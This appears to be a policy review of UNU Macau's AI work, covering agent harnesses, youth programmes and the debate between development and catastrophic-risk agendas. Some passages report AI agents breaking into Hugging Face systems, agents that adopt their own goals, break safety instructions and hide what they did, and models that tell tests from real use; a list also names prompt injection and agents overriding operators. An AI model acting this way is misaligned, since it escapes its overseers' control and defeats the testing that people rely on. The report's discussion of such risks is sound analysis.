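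### Models, harnesses and what surrounds them

The second report is about AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* covers the software around the model. Its only author is Jia'an Liu, a research assistant at UNU Macau who also worked on the digital public goods study. UNU Macau released the report on 21 July 2026 with a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily reflect UNU's official policies or positions.

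Liu gives the example of an aid agency whose agent sorts case reports that arrive in several languages. Four terms describe the parts:

- The **model** is the trained language model. It produces text, including requests to use a tool.
- The **environment** is what the agent works on, here the incoming messages, case files and databases.
- The **platform** is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent, such as a company's model service or an app marketplace.
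- The **harness** is the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and turns its output into actions.

In Liu's example, the harness gives the agent no general internet access, sends difficult cases to a person, and requires two people to approve anything that affects someone's status as a beneficiary. With a less restrictive harness, the same model could remove a family from an aid list by itself. An agency that has approved the model therefore still knows very little about whether the agent is safe to use. Chin and colleagues had complained that regulators test finished applications and neglect the models underneath. Liu adds the harness as a third thing to check.

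Results from several benchmarks support judging the model and harness together. On WildClawBench, a set of long computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.4 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 56.8 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. In another experiment, researchers kept the underlying model much the same while software revised the harness ten times, and the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent.

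Written instructions can help too. On SkillsBench, adding files of carefully prepared guidance raised the average pass rate from 24.3 to 40.6 per cent across seven combinations of model and harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 27.7 per cent with the files, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22.0 per cent without them. This comparison is of limited use to a buyer, who could give the same files to the larger model. Guidance that the models wrote for themselves had little or no benefit.

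Liu is less convincing on whether better models will make harnesses less important. He cites benchmarks on which GPT-4 systems completed about 15 per cent of tasks, far below people's scores. Those results date from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show which failures remain in 2026 models. He does call the question open, and says his recommendations hold either way.

### How small errors add up

Liu uses a short calculation to explain why long tasks are difficult. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing *n* steps is then 0.99^*n*:

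- For 100 steps, 0.99^100 ≈ 0.366, or about 37 per cent.
- For 500 steps, 0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or under 1 per cent.

A harness can improve these odds by catching errors before they do damage. If it caught and repaired nine errors in ten, each step would be 99.9 per cent reliable, and the agent would complete about 90 per cent of 100-step tasks and 61 per cent of 500-step tasks. Agents also detect some of their own mistakes, for instance when a program they wrote fails to run, so the original figures are too pessimistic for many tasks.

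Liu adds that success falls faster if errors tend to follow one another. But if average accuracy per step stays at 99 per cent, success falls more slowly, because clustered errors leave more tasks with none. If errors came in runs averaging five steps, about 81 per cent of 100-step tasks would have no errors. Liu may be thinking of a first mistake that makes later ones more likely, which would add errors to tasks that had already gone wrong but would not make the first mistake more common.

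### Rules for harnesses, and who can build them

The risks Liu lists are prompt injection, excessive tool access and mishandled credentials, memory poisoning, unauditable summaries of past work, privilege escalation through sub-agents, compromised add-ons, compounding errors, and agents that override their operators' intentions.

Liu's main proposal is that regulators and buyers approve the model, the harness and the application separately. He says buyers should ask whether they can read an agent's records, stop it safely, recover from its mistakes and switch to another model, and should sometimes accept a lower benchmark score to get these abilities. He also wants governments to treat add-ons like any other part of the software supply chain, train the people who supervise agents, and fund research comparing harnesses. He recommends stricter checks for agents that can send messages or alter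 a database than for those that only read documents.

The other proposals are meant to help poorer institutions. Liu expects organisations with strong engineering teams to build agents they can inspect and repair, and the rest to depend on hosted systems they cannot examine, adapt or easily replace. He recommends free reference harnesses, shared test environments in many languages, template contracts for buyers, and technical help.

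This is plausible, but Liu has little direct evidence for it. He writes that a competent harness costs about as much to build as the model costs to run, but gives no figures. He also cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, but this measures diplomatic participation rather than engineering skill. Liu's own comparison of 14 agent systems and software libraries lists ten as open source, so the code is often already available. People who can run it securely are probably scarcer, which makes training and technical help more urgent than another free harness.

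### KITA AI

UNU Macau has also helped build a system of AI agents with AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria. According to UNU Macau's *KITA AI*, a user enters a policy problem, and the system gathers local information and creates a council of AI agents to represent the people affected. The agents make proposals, cite sources and object to one another's arguments. The system then estimates the proposals' effects and compares them with the SDGs and local ethical frameworks, and a human policymaker makes the decision.

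If a ministry were considering a new dam, for example, one agent might represent farmers and another the electricity company. This could help officials notice an objection early. But the farmer's views would come from a language model and whatever documents it had, and real farmers might care about something else. De Wilde and colleagues warned of this danger when they wrote about officials generating data on marginalised groups without consulting them. UNU Macau says KITA AI can check itself against historical cases, but its description of the system gives no results. A useful test would compare the simulated objections with those residents raised at real public meetings.

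### Competitions, classes and research on young people

Most of the institute's work with young people is training or publicity. In October 2025 it held a three-day series of events in Macau with a youth competition, an AI conference and an AI Education Day. UNU Macau counted more than 800 participants from over 30 countries. Pastorin (2025) reported in *UNU Macau AI Conference 2025 draws over 500 global participants* that the conference alone had over 500 participants and 30 sessions. The casino company Galaxy sponsored it, and one session presented four projects on AI education for young people.

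The 2025 competition asked teams to apply AI to the SDGs. One organiser told the Macau Post Daily of hopes that teams would test their ideas in the markets of Macau and "greater China". At AI Education Day, students from primary school to university joined workshops and games about the SDGs, and Marwala chaired a panel on generative AI in higher education, according to UNU Macau (2025). Macau's education bureau supported the day, and UNU Macau thanked another casino company, Wynn, for sponsoring the venue.

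Education was the theme of the whole conference on 25 and 26 November 2026, which had the title "AI × Education: AI for Learning, Learning for AI". Its programme included the final of that year's youth competition. UNU Macau's *Four Youth Teams Recognised at the AI for SDGs* (2026) reports 314 applications from 128 countries and regions. Twelve international teams and three from Macau secondary schools reached the final, and four won prizes:

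- Ishara AI, from Kenya, uses an animated figure to present lessons in Kenyan Sign Language.
- DED IA, from Brazil, helps state-school teachers prepare lessons and exams from official textbooks.
- BuddyAI, from South Africa, offers tutoring over WhatsApp in pupils' home languages.
- Pocket Lab, from Macau, simulates chemistry experiments without an internet connection.

These are sensible responses to the shortages of language data, teachers and connectivity that the institute writes about. The announcement does not report whether pupils learned more with any of them. Similarly, UNU Macau's published figures for its youth programmes cover attendance, applications and prizes, but not what participants knew before and afterwards. Testing even one winning tool in a few schools, with similar classes for comparison, would be more informative than attracting more applications.

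In July 2026 UNU Macau (2026) announced another programme, the UNU Hub on Responsible and Inclusive AI for Global South Youth Empowerment, or RISE-hub, with China Agricultural University and the part of Tencent that runs its social projects. The partners want to teach AI skills across the Global South. So far this is a plan, and the announcement is not evidence that the training works.

The institute's research on young people and generative AI also seems to be just beginning. Wong studies how generative AI affects ethics and education, and Stuart leads work on young people's experiences with AI. In September 2026, UNU Macau was still recruiting two consultants for research on human-AI interaction and AI in education, and an intern for work on AI in higher education. Its home page featured a blog post on media literacy among women in Macau, but no completed study of how young people use generative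 AI.

### The hubs and the network

UNU Macau has also set up hubs at three Chinese universities. The first, at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, opened in 2025 and covers humanitarian innovation and technology. Pastorin (2026) reported in *UNU Macau launches 2 hubs in Chinese mainland* that two more followed in April 2026. The hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing plans to monitor AI risks, evaluate systems ethically and help develop standards. The hub at East China Normal University in Shanghai will study AI in finance, including risk analysis and access to financial services in the Global South.

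The hubs have produced little public work beyond their launches. East China Normal University signed an internship agreement with UNU Macau in July 2026, but the institute has made similar agreements with Chinese universities that have no hub. The Tsinghua hub could add most to the work on safety rules if it publishes its risk monitoring, including its methods and any findings unfavourable to Chinese companies.

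The UNU Global AI Network has grown from just over 50 members at its launch to 124 institutions in 36 countries, according to the institute's annual report for 2025. Its most substantial product is still the study by Chin and colleagues. A second study led by members in Africa or Latin America, regions the first left out, would make better use of the network's growth.

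## The institute's priorities and catastrophic-risk work compared

UNU Macau's work on AI stems mostly from concern that people in poorer countries will gain little from the technology and have little say over it. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry that advanced AI could help somebody kill on a huge scale or slip out of human control. Researchers in both areas call their subject "AI safety" and want the attention of the same ministers and UN committees.

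### The case for putting development first

The International Telecommunication Union reports that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries, and estimates that closing the gap by 2030 would cost 2.6 to 2.8 trillion dollars. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026) cites these figures; Danish works for the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries. A pupil who cannot get online this year misses this year's tutoring, and recognising that loss does not require a forecast about future AI. The UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General in 2023, called such losses "missed uses" in *Governing AI for Humanity*.

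Countries that delay may also struggle to catch up. Danish warns that countries could get stuck supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere, much as Kenyan workers labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Over a billion young people will join the workforce in developing countries in the next decade, and many will be untrained if governments wait for the technology to stabilise.

Liu also cites the advisory body's count of membership in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so it overstates how far poorer countries are excluded from AI governance as a whole. But the initiatives it covers matter because national rules often follow benchmarks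 from groups like these, as Chin and colleagues found.

People who argue this way still think safety is important. To them, a medical chatbot that gives bad advice in Khmer is a safety failure, and one that testing in English will never reveal. Marwala made the general point at the institute's 2026 youth competition, where, according to UNU Macau, he said that the best technology "serves real people and meets real needs".

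The case is weaker on whether AI will bring benefits. Danish accepts that AI brings none by itself, and that adopting it could eliminate jobs without raising productivity.

### Two countries ahead, 191 behind

Stephen Jackson, the UN's resident coordinator in China, opened the second day of the institute's conference on AI and education on 26 November 2026. He said that the AI divide was no longer just between North and South, and that two countries were ahead while the rest were rushing to catch up, according to *IA* (2026), a story in the Macau Portuguese-language newspaper Hoje Macau. He saw a real danger that the other 191 UN members would fall behind. Some 650 million people have no steady electricity supply and 2.25 billion have no regular internet access, and Jackson asked how they could benefit from AI or help develop it.

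The newspaper also cited figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States received about 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent and the rest of the world 18 per cent.

These numbers fit Jackson's picture only partly. The United States added seven times as much capacity as China, and China added less than the other 191 states together. Per person, the United States added roughly 30 times as much as China, and China about two and a half times as much as the rest of the world. The United States is ahead on computing, and China's place beside it owes more to its models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded from one of these, DeepSeek-R1, that Chinese developers could compete at the frontier, as they explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The figures also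 count machines by location, and the people using them may live elsewhere.

If Jackson is right, "Global South" is a poor guide to who lacks AI. Germany and Malawi are on one side of his divide, and China, which negotiates at the UN alongside the developing countries, is on the other. The advisory body ran into this problem in 2024 when it wrote that developing countries hosted none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models, which can only be true if China is not counted as a developing country.

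Yet a German hospital with no German model can rent an American one, while a clinic in Malawi may not have the electricity to run a computer. The old term still describes the clinic's shortage fairly well. UNU Macau could avoid a lot of confusion by saying which shortage it means. Jackson's version is also slightly awkward for UNU Macau, which is based in China, has hubs at Chinese universities and has taken money from SenseTime and Tencent. On his account, these partners come from one of the two leading countries, and some have products to sell to the other 191 countries.

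The concentration may not last. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, who served on the advisory body, expects an investment bubble to deflate and smaller, more varied models to spread, with much wider participation. She said this in an interview that Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026) published on 7 December, but did not say when it would happen.

The newspaper says both were in Macau for a UNU conference but does not name it. Given the timing, it was probably the November meeting described in United Nations University's *UNU Macau AI Conference 2026*, but the conference page lists no speakers to confirm this.

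### The case for putting catastrophe first

Catastrophic-risk researchers want good evidence that a powerful AI system is safe before it is used, because some harms cannot be reversed. A school can withdraw a biased AI exam grader and mark the papers again, but nobody can recall an engineered pathogen or an AI system that has copied itself out of its operators' reach. The researchers do not think they have to show that disaster is likely, because they consider a modest chance of irreversible harm enough to justify asking for that evidence.

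Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. He says that loss of control requires an AI system with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind BLOOM. Bengio says in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory.

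The panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security will help only until the agents learn to plan around it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider its uncertainty a reason to be less cautious.

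Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts. Its 2026 edition found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This matters because testing is the main safeguard that most governments have in mind. The same edition also covered the divide that concerns UNU Macau, reporting that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

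The other part of the case is the speed of AI progress. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. At that rate, it would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in two years, which is a short time to negotiate anything at the UN. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

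This case does not adequately explain the steps from a break-in that people stopped to a disaster that they could not stop. The irreversibility of a harm also does not determine how much to spend on preventing it.

### Four points of comparison

The two sides list different harms. Danish writes about lost jobs, dependence and environmental damage. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It argues that the major powers increasingly agree on these risks, while India and many countries of the Global South ask who will have access to the best models. Singer and colleagues found a similar split among government safety institutes,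 some of which work mainly on problems like privacy and bias and others on catastrophe. UNU Macau's work includes both kinds of concern, since Chin and colleagues defined safety to include harm to the whole world and called the neglect of extreme risks a blind spot.

Catastrophic-risk proposals usually focus on the model, because instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous whoever asks for them. South Korea and China both use a reference point of about 10^26 training calculations to help identify the most advanced systems, according to GCSP. Several governments also want tests before release. Danish focuses more on how AI is used, and recommends general rules for AI, stricter ones for particular industries and regular feedback on what works.

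AI agents are blurring this distinction. The UN panel now thinks the problem is moving from models to agents, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, wants checks on both the AI and the system around it. Liu had proposed much the same for agent harnesses two months earlier. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. This is a fair warning to both sides, because a rule about models or harnesses still needs a person or company who has to obey it.

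The catastrophic-risk side has a practical argument for letting small groups decide, which is that only a few governments have frontier developers to inspect. An American executive order of June 2026, for example, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The development side replies that the consequences will reach other countries too. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the point in Shanghai in July, saying that every nation "needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Chin and colleagues want equal standing for all states, but they also suggest that national AI safety institutes, which most countries do not have, lead the testing of the most capable models.

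Both sides see the matter as urgent, but they differ when the evidence is unclear. A catastrophic-risk researcher would hold a new model back. A health minister with too few doctors might want to try it, and could argue that each month of delay also harms people. Danish describes governments as caught between the risks of acting too early and too late. UNU Macau is usually closer to the minister's position, and speakers at its 2024 conference told developing countries to choose a few sectors for early adoption. Its reports of 2025 and 2026 are more cautious. One proposes binding tests for high-risk systems and another proposes strict checks on agents, but they leave testing for dangerous abilities to other organisations.

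### Does one agenda take from the other?

Experiments on public opinion suggest that catastrophic-risk work does not distract people from harms AI already causes, contrary to what its critics say. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

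In China, too, interest in extreme risks had not displaced development. Singer and colleagues studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents the country abroad on catastrophic risks. In 2025 the network had no visible role in testing models at home, and the government's priority was still economic growth.

Neither example traces spending, and the critics could be right about some budgets, though they are probably wrong about the largest. Ending all research on catastrophic risk would pay for very little of a $2.6 trillion internet connection programme. Officials' time is a more serious constraint. A small foreign ministry may have one person for all digital policy, who cannot attend a meeting on frontier models and another on school internet access at the same time. The objection is therefore strongest for the governments that UNU Macau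 tries to serve.

### Would poorer countries suffer most?

Catastrophic-risk researchers can answer that their work also serves poorer countries, because those countries would suffer most from a disaster they had no power to prevent. They are mostly right that poorer countries lack this power, since a government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot order one to stop.

Who would suffer most depends on the disaster. If people everywhere lost control of AI, being rich would not help much. A cyberattack might first hit the countries that run their hospitals and power grids online, though a country with few engineers would take longer to recover.

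Covid-19 is the closest recent comparison for an engineered disease, and its toll on poorer countries was mixed. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Lower-middle-income countries, with over two-fifths of the world's people, had 53 per cent of those deaths, while low-income countries, with about 9 per cent of the people, had 4 per cent. Low-income countries have young populations, which protected them from a disease that mainly killed the old, but their death records are poor, so the true figure is uncertain. The distribution of deaths would be very different for a pathogen that killed children.

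A finance minister in a low-income country could accept all this and still prefer to spend on clinics, which help against ordinary diseases as well as engineered ones. That seems reasonable. It also gives the country a reason to seek a say in how other countries test their AI models, since joining those discussions costs much less than building a hospital.

### Do open models close gaps or spread danger?

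The advisory body wanted shared resources for all countries, including open models. Open models are attractive because 191 countries together have only 18 per cent of the new computing capacity, and a country that cannot afford to train a model may be able to run one. In January 2025, for example, a Chinese company let anyone download DeepSeek-R1, a model good enough to disrupt financial markets.

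Stinckwich's interviewees warned that the same freedom lets people remove the safeguards. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's engagement abroad had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of its frontier models at home. A ministry that adopts a Chinese open model may therefore be relying on safety tests that nobody has done. The same is true of an American open model if its developer skipped the tests.

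Regulating models according to size could partly resolve this conflict. A health assistant in Khmer needs far less than 10^26 calculations of training, so a government could encourage small open models and still require tests before anyone releases the weights of the most capable ones. As methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold will be able to do what only frontier models can do now, and GCSP notes that any threshold would need regular review.

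Both sides have little evidence. Stinckwich and colleagues did not measure who gained from any open system, and the worst misuse of open models has been predicted but not observed. But a government can end a delay at any time, while nobody can recall a model once it is openly released. This is a reason to test the few most capable models before release, provided that the tests are quick and poorer countries can see the results.

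### Three new forums

The UN's scientific panel has done the most to combine the two agendas. Its preliminary report covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, who warned that people will miss out on AI's promised gains if the world does not change course.

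The advisory body, which first proposed such a panel, had imagined quarterly digests on AI and the SDGs and special reports on new risks. The panel's first thematic brief covered the Hugging Face break-in. That was a sensible choice in September 2026, but poorer countries will soon want one on farming or health. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like this need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and weaken when they lose the balance between them.

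The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies, civil society organisations and other interested groups. The UN scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026, a week after the panel's report. The Dialogue gives the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives a place to speak, but it does not oblige companies to test anything. The advisory body had suggested two meetings a year, one giving more time to opportunities and the other to risks. That split would make it easy for people focused on opportunities and people focused on risks to avoid listening to each other.

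The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, is much closer to the development agenda. Representatives of 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to the Global South. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing.

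Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Divided equally among the 134 countries Oweke represented, the places would train seven or eight people per country a year. The founding agreement commits the organisation to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but the report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no duty to test models or report incidents. With China as host, the organisation could ask Chinese developers to test their open models for dangerous abilities and share the results with members that use those models.
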